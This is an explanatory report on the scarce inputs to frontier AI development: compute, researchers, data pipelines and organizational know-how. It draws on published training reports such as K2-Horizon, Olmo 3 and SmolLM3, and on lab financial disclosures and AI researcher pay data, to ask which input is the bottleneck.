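# Research talent, data pipelines and organizational know-how as scarce inputs to frontier AI

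## What goes into a frontier model, and what makes an input scarce?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. Most frontier models are large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous quantities of it. Further training turns them into assistants that can write, program and carry out tasks. Developers build frontier models from compute (the computing power used to develop and run a model, today supplied by specialized chips in large data centres), data, algorithms, and the work of people who know how to combine these. Researchers, investors and officials disagree about which of the four holds progress back. A government that wants to slow a rival or build its own frontier model would focus on chips if compute is the limit, and on researchers if people are.

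### From raw text to a released model

Most developers publish little about how they build their models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a survey of disclosure across 41 language model releases, found that 37 adequately documented how much data they used. But only three adequately documented the subject matter of that data, and only two documented the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model.

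The development of K2-Horizon, a family of six language models, is unusually easy to follow because the data, code and training logs were published along with the models. The models come from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Their builders, the K2 Team, describe the work in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model has 375 billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that are adjusted during training. It competes with the best models that anyone can download but is somewhat weaker than the strongest closed ones.

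The team first collected text from web crawls, Wikipedia, scientific papers, patents and court records. They removed duplicates and ran classifiers (small programs that score a document) over 7.75 billion web documents to sort them into tiers of quality. They also produced about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic data, including solutions that other models, among them OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote for some 250 million mathematics problems. So even this first stage uses compute. It also needs people willing to read. The team counts reading randomly drawn documents among its most valuable practices, because it exposed many faults in the data pipeline (the people, software and suppliers that produce the training material).

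The next step is to run experiments on small models to catch wrong settings before the large run. One setting is the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments of its parameters. The team first aimed for about 67 million tokens, close to what the Chinese lab DeepSeek had used for a model with a similar data budget. In trials on three small models, halving the scaled-down batch lowered the final training loss (a measure of prediction error) by 2.7 to 5.1%. The gain was smaller on text held out from training, and one of the three models did worse, but the team still halved the batch. Small trials could also be misleading about the mixture of data. The mix that worked best in a model of 1.5 billion parameters was, according to the team's extrapolation, the worst of three candidates at 32 billion.

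Pre-training then takes most of the compute in the final sequence. The model learned to predict the next token over 15.1 trillion tokens, on servers holding eight Nvidia H200 chips each. It uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for any one token, so by a common rule of thumb (six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token) the run took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The loss kept spiking, and the team rewound the run to a point before its latest saved copy 40 times. Near step 199,500, the same spike kept returning on replay until a rewind of about 3,500 steps got past it. Software handles ordinary restarts, but the team deliberately left repeated failures at one spot to an engineer, who examines them and decides how far back to go.

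A middle stage of training, on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from roughly 8,000 tokens to 512,000. In post-training, five copies of the model each practised in a different area, such as web search, tool use or scientific reasoning. They did this in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check of success. The team merged the copies by combining their weights, which took minutes, and then trained the result on demonstrations. Post-training took about 13 days of running time, which is short compared with the effort of writing the tasks and checks. Before release, the team tested the model's capabilities and safety and made compressed versions for smaller machines. The finished weights of the largest model take up 758 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

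*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists fewer than a hundred contributors. Thirteen core contributors worked on the machine learning and infrastructure of pre-training, 30 on post-training data and 20 on evaluation, with much overlap. Some of the credited work did not involve inventing algorithms, such as tuning the connections between chips, fixing bugs in the training framework and "emergency debugging". The same four people (Timm Ruland, David Fitzek, Max Lübbering and Richard Rutmann) are listed under all five training tasks.

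The final training run also uses less compute than the work leading up to it. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the compute used to develop Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Of 8.34 million chip-hours, 82.2% went to experiments, failed runs and comparisons. In the middle stage, where the team tried many data recipes, the share reached 97.5%. Olmo 3 is much smaller than a frontier model, but Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate from financial disclosures that final runs take only 10 to 23% of research and development compute spending at three major AI companies. Most development compute therefore goes to research, and it is useful only when someone has thought of an experiment worth running.

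### Expensive, hard to obtain, or the bottleneck

Economists call an input scarce when people want more of it than is available for free. Chips, researchers and good data are all scarce in this sense, so the definition does not help distinguish between them. Three narrower terms are more useful. An input is expensive if it takes up a large part of the budget. It is hard to obtain if spending more money is not enough to get more of it soon. It is the bottleneck if increasing it by a given percentage would raise output more than increasing any other input by the same percentage.

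Take an invented lab in which every experiment occupies one researcher and 100 chips for a week. With *C* chips and *R* researchers, the lab can run

*E* = min(*C*/100, *R*)

experiments a week, whichever of the two numbers is smaller. Let a chip cost $300 a week and a researcher $20,000, and let recruitment take a year while chips arrive within a month.

| | Chips | Researchers | Weekly cost of chips | Weekly cost of researchers | Experiments | With 10% more chips | With 10% more researchers |
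|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 5,000 | 40 | $1.5 million | $0.8 million | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Lab B | 5,000 | 60 | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | 50 | 55 | 50 |

Chips are the larger expense at both labs, and researchers are harder to obtain at both, but the labs have different bottlenecks. Lab A has idle chips and needs more researchers. Lab B has ten researchers waiting for a machine, so hiring more would only lengthen the queue. With exactly 50 researchers, adding only chips or only researchers would not raise output, so there would be no single bottleneck.

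When the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning, some chips generated the model's attempts at a task while others used those attempts to update the model. Generation took about eight times as long as the matching update, so the updating chips sat idle roughly 75% of the time. Adding more of them would have increased the cost without speeding up training.

Real labs are less rigid than the formula, because a clever researcher can design an experiment that needs fewer chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. The invented labs still show why a bottleneck can last. If Lab A could hire ten more people next week at the going wage, it would, and the imbalance would disappear. The imbalance persists because the missing input is also hard to obtain.

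### What a person carries and what an institution holds

Know-how is the input that fits this description best, and also the hardest to define. In *Learning to build the bomb*, an article on how states acquire nuclear expertise, Carrigan (2007) takes two definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons design. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and send in a document. Tacit knowledge is knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people ride bicycles and recognize faces without being able to state the rules they follow.

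The definition covers both knowledge that has not been written down and knowledge that cannot be. Carrigan's example is of the first kind. Iranian engineers had plenty of information on how to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet a significant number of theirs flew apart. They eventually traced the problem to technicians assembling the parts with bare hands, which left enough sweat and skin to unbalance the rotors. Nobody had told them to wear fabric gloves, though the rule is easy to state. Judging how far to rewind a misbehaving training run looks more like the second kind, although an engineer could write down part of the reasoning. The first kind leaks easily, through one conversation or one new employee, while the second passes mainly through practice alongside someone who has the skill, which is why Carrigan considers personal contact the best way to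 transmit it.

A second distinction concerns who holds the knowledge. The K2 engineer who learned to deal with recurring spikes takes that judgement to the next employer. The job-control software, the logs of earlier runs and the saved copies stay behind. So does the program that monitors the loss, which the team modelled on one built for its previous model. It triggers a rewind when ten consecutive loss values exceed 0.97 and one of them exceeds 1.2. A newcomer can easily copy these thresholds, but they suit one particular run, and somebody has to know to reset them for the next. Other knowledge is held by a team rather than any single member, such as who can fix what, whose warnings to take seriously and which shortcuts failed last year. Organizational know-how is the sum of such routines, tools and shared experience. It lets an institution keep doing a job after individuals leave, though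 it does not survive every departure. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) presents constant movement between labs as harmful to the labs themselves, whose research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work well together.

### What can be shared, copied and counted

Inputs also differ in how easily others can use them once one company has them. Only one company can use a chip at a time, and whoever holds it can shut others out. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts this with data and algorithms, which owners can keep secret but anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are published. Chips are also easier to account for than the other inputs, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), because they are specialized and sit in large, power-hungry buildings, while datasets take up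 little space and smaller projects use similar ones.

The table adds fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction of a bomb.

| Input | Does one holder's use exclude another's? | Can it be copied? | Can an outsider count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | No, a factory must make each one | Largely |
| Skilled people | Yes, for a full-time employee | No, training takes years | Heads yes, skill hardly |
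| Organizational know-how | No | Slowly and in part, mostly through people | No |
| Data | No | Yes, given access | Poorly |
| Finished weights | No | Yes, given access | No |
| Fissile material | Yes | No, a plant must produce each kilogram | Yes, by measurement |

The rows for chips and fissile material show the same pattern, and much writing on AI policy builds on this similarity, but it has limits. Border detectors can find uranium and plutonium because they are radioactive, while a crate of chips gives off no such signal, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. The similarity is weaker still for the models that chips produce. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas tests of an AI model can show that it has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Weights also have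 no nuclear counterpart, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records as a weakness of controls on hardware. A thief who steals a file of weights can copy it as often as storage allows, which is impossible with a stolen bomb.

None of these properties shows which input limits progress. Chips, for example, are easy to count, which is a good reason for a treaty to rely on them, but they still may not be the bottleneck.

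### Compute decides, or people do

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025, the American lab Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Labs with less compute could invent better methods, copy other labs' methods, or train on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation. Each approach could close the gap only if it helped them more than it helped the leaders. Invention does not obviously do so, since testing ideas takes compute, and the leaders can copy too. Distillation does favour labs that are behind, and might reduce the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that a large algorithmic breakthrough could change the ranking.

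*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also argues from budgets, noting that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. This argument is weaker than it looks. A lab's largest expense would be a fair guide to what matters most if the lab could buy any amount of anything at market prices, because it would keep moving money towards whatever added most. But if the lab cannot hire the people it wants, or if the know-how is not for sale, its spending understates how much they matter. Lab A, for example, was held back by a shortage of researchers even though it spent nearly twice as much on chips as on researchers.

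The opposing view starts from the fact that chips are a standard product. Anyone with the money and, where necessary, an export licence gets the same H200, so the hardware cannot explain why one buyer does more with it than another. Money does not quickly buy a group of people who have trained large models before, or an institution in which they work well together. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* argues that chips have become easier to get and that a shortage of skilled people now limits AI. This is a venture capital firm's judgement from 2025, and its premise about chips does not hold everywhere, since American export controls still limit what Chinese labs can buy.

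K2-Horizon offers some evidence for both sides. According to MBZUAI (2026), the institute was founded in May 2025 and has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi, to draw on the world's main pools of AI talent. Even a sponsor that could pay for the chips had to go where the researchers were. Yet the institute released its six models only sixteen months after its founding, so money assembled a capable team fairly quickly, although the team also drew on an earlier model's code and text written by other labs' models.

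Rankings of labs cannot show which of the two views is right, because the labs with the most compute probably also have the best researchers. The informative cases are those where compute and talent do not go together, and some exist. Epoch AI observes that the best American and Chinese models are not always the ones trained with the most compute, and suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained less from their compute than their size would suggest.

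## How much do AI labs pay for people and for computing, and what do the prices show?

Few AI labs publish accounts, but enough figures exist to compare what some of them spend on people and on compute. Epoch AI compiled breakdowns for Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), shown here in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
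|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | (see above) | 86 | 48 |
| Compute as a share of the total | 70.1% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Staff as a share of the total | At most 29.9% | 15.3% | 23.1% |

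The Chinese figures are more reliable because both companies went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a December 2025 article in The Information, a technology news site. The article reported that the company's "optimistic" projection was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies spending of $9.7 billion. It also reported training costs of $4.1 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. None of the three breakdowns lists data suppliers separately.

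### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

Anthropic published better figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, and in the November amendments. They broadly support Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion for compute in 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile, cites the filing for compute and infrastructure costs of $4.4 billion in the first nine months of that year. Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is plausible because these costs were about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

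Anthropic's staff probably cost much less than $2.9 billion in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports personnel expenses of $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% on a year earlier, which implies about $540 million for the first half of 2025. Even if staff cost twice as much in the second half, the 2025 total would be about $1.6 billion, or 17% of Epoch AI's estimate of total spending.

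Since then, the gap between spending on compute and spending on staff has widened. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports what the company spent on staff in the same quarter. Compute therefore made up about 56% of Anthropic's $17.5 billion in operating expenses and staff about 10%, even though its workforce had grown from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

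The 10% depends on what counts as pay. Anthropic also booked $2 billion in the quarter to match employees' donations to charity, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Counting that as a staff cost would raise the 10% to about 21%. Much of the pay itself is in shares. Anthropic's adjusted profit margin of 15% excludes share-based pay and the donations. Comparing it with the official operating loss of $567 million implies about $1.1 billion of share-based pay, roughly two thirds of the quarter's staff costs.

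Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it now uses. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that its purchase and lease obligations, nearly all for computing, came to $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September, about ten times the yearly cost of staff at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these even if it doesn't use the capacity, though it can cancel whatever Microsoft fails to deliver. Such contracts let a lab reserve chips a decade ahead, while its researchers remain free to resign.

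Long contracts do not help a lab that needs chips this month. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter compute bill, on short-term capacity that "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year deals, according to its filing (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the time, and *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The higher price of short-term capacity suggests that compute is hard to obtain as well as expensive.

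### What researchers earn

Kabir's figure works out to about $107,000 a month for each Anthropic employee, or nearly $1.3 million a year. This average includes all employees, even salespeople and lawyers, and the filing does not support a separate figure for researchers.

Reports of employees' wealth give much larger numbers. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that, at the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic's staff held about $232 billion, or an average of $44 million each, and at least 400 early employees held $100 million or more. If the total includes the seven cofounders, whose stakes Fore puts at about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else falls to about $17.5 million. Either way, most of this wealth came from the rise in the share price rather than from what Anthropic agreed to pay for anyone's work. Investors valued the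 company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed, so a new employee who received $1 million of shares that March would have held about $24 million by the listing, before allowing for dilution from new shares.

Figures for the largest individual offers are mostly rumours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he was describing a competitor's offers. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had recruited a 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years. Kabir mentions a Meta package "reportedly worth more than $1 billion", whose recipient left in September 2026 after one year. None of these figures comes from a published contract. Such packages usually consist largely of shares received over several years, so someone who leaves after one year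 may collect only a fraction of the reported total.

Government records are more reliable, though older. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links researchers' publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings, and follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. It counts people as AI researchers if they published more in AI or an adjacent topic than in any other field. In 2015 dollars, earnings at the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. Earnings at the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew about fivefold, to $1.5 million.

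Ordinary pay rose much less. Men in industry earned an average of about $120,000 a year in 2001–2010 and $158,000 in 2011–2021, while women earned $88,000 and $113,000. Researchers who left a university permanently for industry gained 63% in pay relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. The data end before the release of ChatGPT, miss most consulting income, and leave out lab employees who never published a paper.

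### Why a small share of spending does not mean that people are plentiful

Suppose that progress depends on research labour *L* and on research and training compute *C* as follows:

*P* ∝ *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to represent how researchers and compute make each other more useful. In this formula, 10% more labour, including work done by AI, raises progress by 5.4%, while 10% more compute raises it by 4.4%, so labour is narrowly the bottleneck. The calculation doesn't use wages or chip prices.

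A lab that can buy as much labour and compute as it likes at fixed prices makes the most progress by spending 55% of its budget on labour and 45% on compute, the same proportions as the exponents. Anthropic was far from this split in 2025, when it spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute and perhaps $1.6 billion on all its staff. If the formula were right, an extra dollar spent on research staff would have added about three times as much progress as an extra dollar spent on compute. Anthropic would therefore have wanted to hire many more people, so something must have prevented it from doing so.

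But the exponents are assumptions. If they were 0.28 for labour and 0.72 for compute, the same spending would have been close to ideal and would give no sign of a shortage of people. The budget can't show which exponents are right, because that depends on how much another researcher or another chip adds to progress, which financial accounts don't record.

Labs also have an ordinary commercial reason to stop hiring early. A lab with 1,000 researchers on $1 million a year each might have to offer $1.1 million to attract 50 more. If it then had to raise everyone else's pay to match, the 50 recruits would cost $55 million and the raises another $100 million, or $3.1 million per recruit. The lab would turn away people worth $2 million or $3 million a year to it, and its wage bill would stay small even though it was short of researchers.

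### Why very high pay does not make people the bottleneck

High pay has an explanation that needs no general shortage of people. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute, and one researcher finds ways to get 1% more out of it, perhaps by spotting hopeless experiments before they run. The lab would otherwise have to buy 1% more compute to get the same result, so the researcher is worth

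0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year.

At a lab that spends $400 million, the same person is worth $4 million. Both budgets are realistic. Anthropic's compute bill was $433 million in 2023 and is now running at close to $40 billion a year, a quarter of which would cover the $10 billion in the example. Growing compute budgets raise the pay of anyone who can make compute more productive.

The $100 million is the most the lab would pay. Actual pay depends on the researcher's other offers and the lab's other candidates. If the only other bidder spends $2 billion on research compute, that bidder will offer at most $20 million, and the larger lab needs to offer only slightly more. If the two bidders are the same size, the researcher can get most of the $100 million. Pay therefore partly reflects how much compute the second-highest bidder has. If another candidate would raise productivity by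 0.9% and accept $5 million, the lab would do better to hire that person than to pay the star more than $15 million.

Compute could still be the bottleneck even if a lab pays one researcher $100 million. Suppose the lab in the example employs 1,000 researchers, and that hiring 100 more of ordinary ability would raise its output by 2%, while 10% more compute would raise it by 5%. Compute would then be the bottleneck, although the lab is right to pay one researcher a fortune. The salary reflects how much one exceptional person adds to what a very large budget produces. To tell whether researchers are the bottleneck, we need to know how much the lab would gain from having more of them in general.

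Competition widens the difference. A lab whose model is slightly better, or arrives slightly earlier, can charge more until the others catch up. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan quotes the company's estimate that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million compared with the quarter before. If one researcher's work raised revenue by 1% in such a quarter, it would bring in an extra $170 million. Much of this might come from customers who would otherwise have paid a competitor, in which case the researcher is worth a great deal to the employer but adds much less to the progress of AI as a whole.

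### Stars, shortages or secrets

High pay could mean that a few people are far better than the rest, that labs are short of researchers in general, or that firms are buying secrets and keeping them from competitors. Training or admitting thousands more researchers would help a great deal if the shortage is general, but much less if only a few stars matter. If labs are mainly bidding for secrets, they are moving knowledge from one company to another, and high pay is weak evidence of what limits the field.

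The three explanations predict different patterns of pay.

| Explanation | Whose pay should rise most? | Does the last employer matter? | What should happen at the new lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people are far better | The best researchers' | Little, once their ability is known | A lasting improvement |
| More researchers of any kind would help | Everyone's, including beginners' | Little | Improvement roughly in line with numbers hired |
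| Firms are buying secrets | That of people who have just left a leading lab | A lot, but less with each month away | A quick gain that fades as the secrets age |

The census data, at least up to 2021, favour exceptional ability over a general shortage of researchers as the explanation for high pay. Top pay in industry more than tripled while average pay rose by about a third, and a general shortage should have raised ordinary researchers' pay by more than that. The median age of top earners in industry also fell from 44 to 41, so the gains were not simply a reward for long service. But growing compute budgets would produce much the same pattern even if the best researchers were only slightly better than their colleagues, because a 1% advantage that was worth little in 2001 is worth millions now.

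Anthropic's hiring looks more like a general shortage. The company multiplied its workforce by 5.6 in 21 months, at an average cost of nearly $1.3 million a year per person. But its revenue grew even faster, and many of the new employees may be selling or supporting products rather than doing research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also points out that the prospectus makes automated research central to the business. The company may therefore not expect to need researchers in the same proportions for long.

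The evidence that labs pay for secrets is weaker. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained over six times as many patents. Firms evidently keep more of what these researchers discover, but most of them came from universities, which have few secrets to protect. The Meta recruit who left after a year might have shared everything useful by then, or might have disliked the job.

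A forced wait between jobs would show more clearly whether firms are paying for secrets or skill. Six months away from work makes secrets stale but hardly affects ability, so offers should fall sharply if firms are paying for secrets and stay about the same if they are paying for skill. Comparing starting salaries for people of similar ability at labs with similar compute budgets would help identify a general shortage of talent. If firms hire people mainly to keep them from competitors, some of those people should be well paid and have little to do.

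### The chip makers' share

Scarcity raises Nvidia's earnings as well as researchers' pay. The company, which designs most of the chips that AI developers buy, reported a gross margin of 75% for the financial year that ended in January 2025, so customers paid four times what its products cost to make. Similarly, the top 1% of researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% at universities, so about 80% of the industry figure was a premium over academic pay.

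The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because Nvidia also has to pay for designing its next chip out of its margin, and professors accept lower salaries partly in return for freedom to choose their own work. Still, scarcity appears to account for a large part of both prices. High salaries don't prove that people are the bottleneck, since by the same reasoning high chip margins would prove that chips are, and the definition used here allows only one bottleneck at a time.

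How long each price stays high depends on how fast supply can grow. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. No system for training researchers grows that fast. Yet Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, so the company has had to take a larger share of the supply, pay more for it, or both. Shortages can also move along the supply chain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, although some of that increase may come from chips having more memory rather than from higher memory prices.

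Part of what labs spend on compute is a payment for know-how. Few companies can design a leading AI chip or manufacture one reliably, and their engineers' experience is one reason competitors have not driven down these companies' profit margins. Labs record the whole purchase as compute, so their accounts understate what the industry pays for skilled people, many of whom work for its suppliers.

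## What do experienced labs know that their papers leave out?

Company accounts reveal know-how only indirectly, and most technical papers aren't much better. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". A few teams have published their mistakes along with their results. The most candid account is *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models. It describes how a small team trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens.

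### Choosing small experiments

No lab can afford to try every idea at full size, so engineers test ideas on smaller models or in shorter runs. An ablation is a test that changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Hugging Face ran more than 100 of them for SmolLM3, many on a 1-billion-parameter model that took about a day and a half to train on eight chips. Engineers need these tests because intuition is unreliable. For example, training on academic papers can make a small model worse because their style is narrow and specialized, even though they look like excellent training material.

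The hard part is knowing which results from small models will hold at full size. Hugging Face's team rules out a change if it hurts a small model, but if the change helps, the team tests it for longer before relying on it.

Some findings fit into a formula. The team behind *K2-Horizon* tried different learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters) on small models. The best rate η fell roughly with the square root of *N*, the number of parameters in use for each token:

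η ∝ *N*<sup>−1/2</sup>

The team trained its 7-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Its 32-billion-parameter model has about 4.6 times as many parameters, so the rule gives 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> / √4.6, or 1.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. The team used 1.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for that model.

Yet Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Olmo 3*, giving their 32-billion-parameter model twice the learning rate of their 7-billion-parameter one. They explain that the larger model's batches were also twice as large, which partly compensates, whereas both K2 models used the same batch size. To use the formula well, a lab has to know what else must stay the same.

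Small runs are even less informative about stability. In Hugging Face's experience, larger models are more fragile. But the K2 team trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model on the same text in the same order, under the same scaled recipe, and had to rewind the smaller one 43 times and the larger one only 13 times.

### Repairing a run that goes wrong

An early record of this work is the logbook that Meta's engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model released in 2022. Over about two months on 992 chips, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers swapped out more than 100 servers. When the loss began to climb, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model.

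Restarting is still the usual first response to a spike, and the K2 team relied on it throughout. Engineers would like an earlier warning, and one candidate is the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the current batch pushes the parameters to change. In K2's largest model, it helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps beforehand, when the spike may already have begun.

DeepSeek found that restarting was not enough for V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized blocks, called experts. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and the router seemed to make them worse. DeepSeek found two remedies:

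- The model chooses experts using a slightly older copy of its parameters, so that the router and the rest of the model no longer change in lockstep. This adds about 20% to the running time, so the software rewinds briefly and switches it on only after a spike.
- The software limits certain values inside the experts, keeping one set between −10 and 10 and capping another at 10.

Both remedies worked, but DeepSeek cannot fully explain why. Its engineers could write them down, which makes them explicit knowledge, but without a theory nobody can be sure when they will work elsewhere.

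*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the Chinese lab Moonshot stabilized its Kimi K2 model by limiting its attention scores, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. *Motif 3* (2026) adopted the same technique, but in early experiments it repeatedly shrank one set of weights faster than training could restore them, until they collapsed towards zero. Several attention heads share those weights in Motif 3, so the developers had to adapt the technique.

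Some teams avoid most of the trouble. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single spike in an entire run and credits detailed monitoring of the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and of individual experts. The developers had learned which failures tend to recur and designed their monitoring to catch them. They did not train a second copy without the monitoring, so it is hard to tell how much it helped.

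### Keeping thousands of chips working together

Chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so one failure can stop all of them. Meta reported in 2024 that 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips were unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 chips would stop about every two days, and a cluster of 100,000 about every half hour. An engineer can restart the smaller cluster by hand, but the larger one needs software that finds the faulty machine, replaces it and resumes training within minutes. A team that has only used 1,000 chips may never have needed to write that software.

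Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on only 384 chips, but training slowed sharply within hours of the main run's launch. The engineers found that the shared storage system was running out of room and removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset while the chips were still using it. They copied the data onto every server and kept a spare server loaded, because filling a replacement took an hour and a half.

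The slowdowns continued. The engineers could reproduce them on any single server, which ruled out faulty hardware. Then they noticed that the slowdowns got worse as the planned length of the run increased. The program that fed data to the chips was building an index that grew with every step. They replaced this program with the loader from their previous model, and the loss became noisier. The old loader read long files straight through, so one bad file of computer code could fill a whole batch. Shuffling the data fixed that. The short ablations had not revealed the slowdown because they used less data and far fewer steps.

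### Judging whether a model is good enough

The most damaging fault in SmolLM3's training went unnoticed at first because the loss fell smoothly and test scores rose after the relaunch. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the model with saved copies of its predecessor, SmolLM2, from the same stage of training. They found that the new model was worse, despite having nearly twice as many parameters and better data.

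The engineers had tested almost every other change but not splitting the new model across two chips, so they suspected the split. Both halves had started from the same random seed, so their initial weights were correlated when they should have been independent. The engineers fixed this by adding each chip's number to its seed, which took little more than one line of code. They found the bug within a day but had to discard the run and start again.

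Anyone could make that repair once told about it, but noticing the problem took people who had trained a similar model and an organization that had kept its intermediate copies. A new team with the same chips and code would have seen a healthy curve and might have finished the run.

Test scores can mislead as well. Small models often do no better than guessing on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, so a useful change may appear to do nothing. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte:

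bits per byte = −log<sub>2</sub>(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

If the answer is four bytes long, a model that gives it a probability of 1/256 scores 2 bits per byte, and one that gives it 1/16 scores 1. Both would usually answer wrongly, but the second has learned more. The team also used 23,000 scores from 70 models to group tests that rank models in similar ways, and dropped tests that were too noisy. The researchers chose the number of groups themselves and moved some tests by hand.

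Loss is only a partial guide to a model's capability. Hugging Face points out that Wikipedia gives a lower loss than ordinary web pages, but only because its text is easier to predict. A model trained on it is not necessarily more capable.

### Dividing the work

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 contributors to a South Korean model. Eighteen worked on the model itself, 20 on data, two on computing infrastructure, and three on business and compliance. If the list is complete, one resignation could have halved the infrastructure team.

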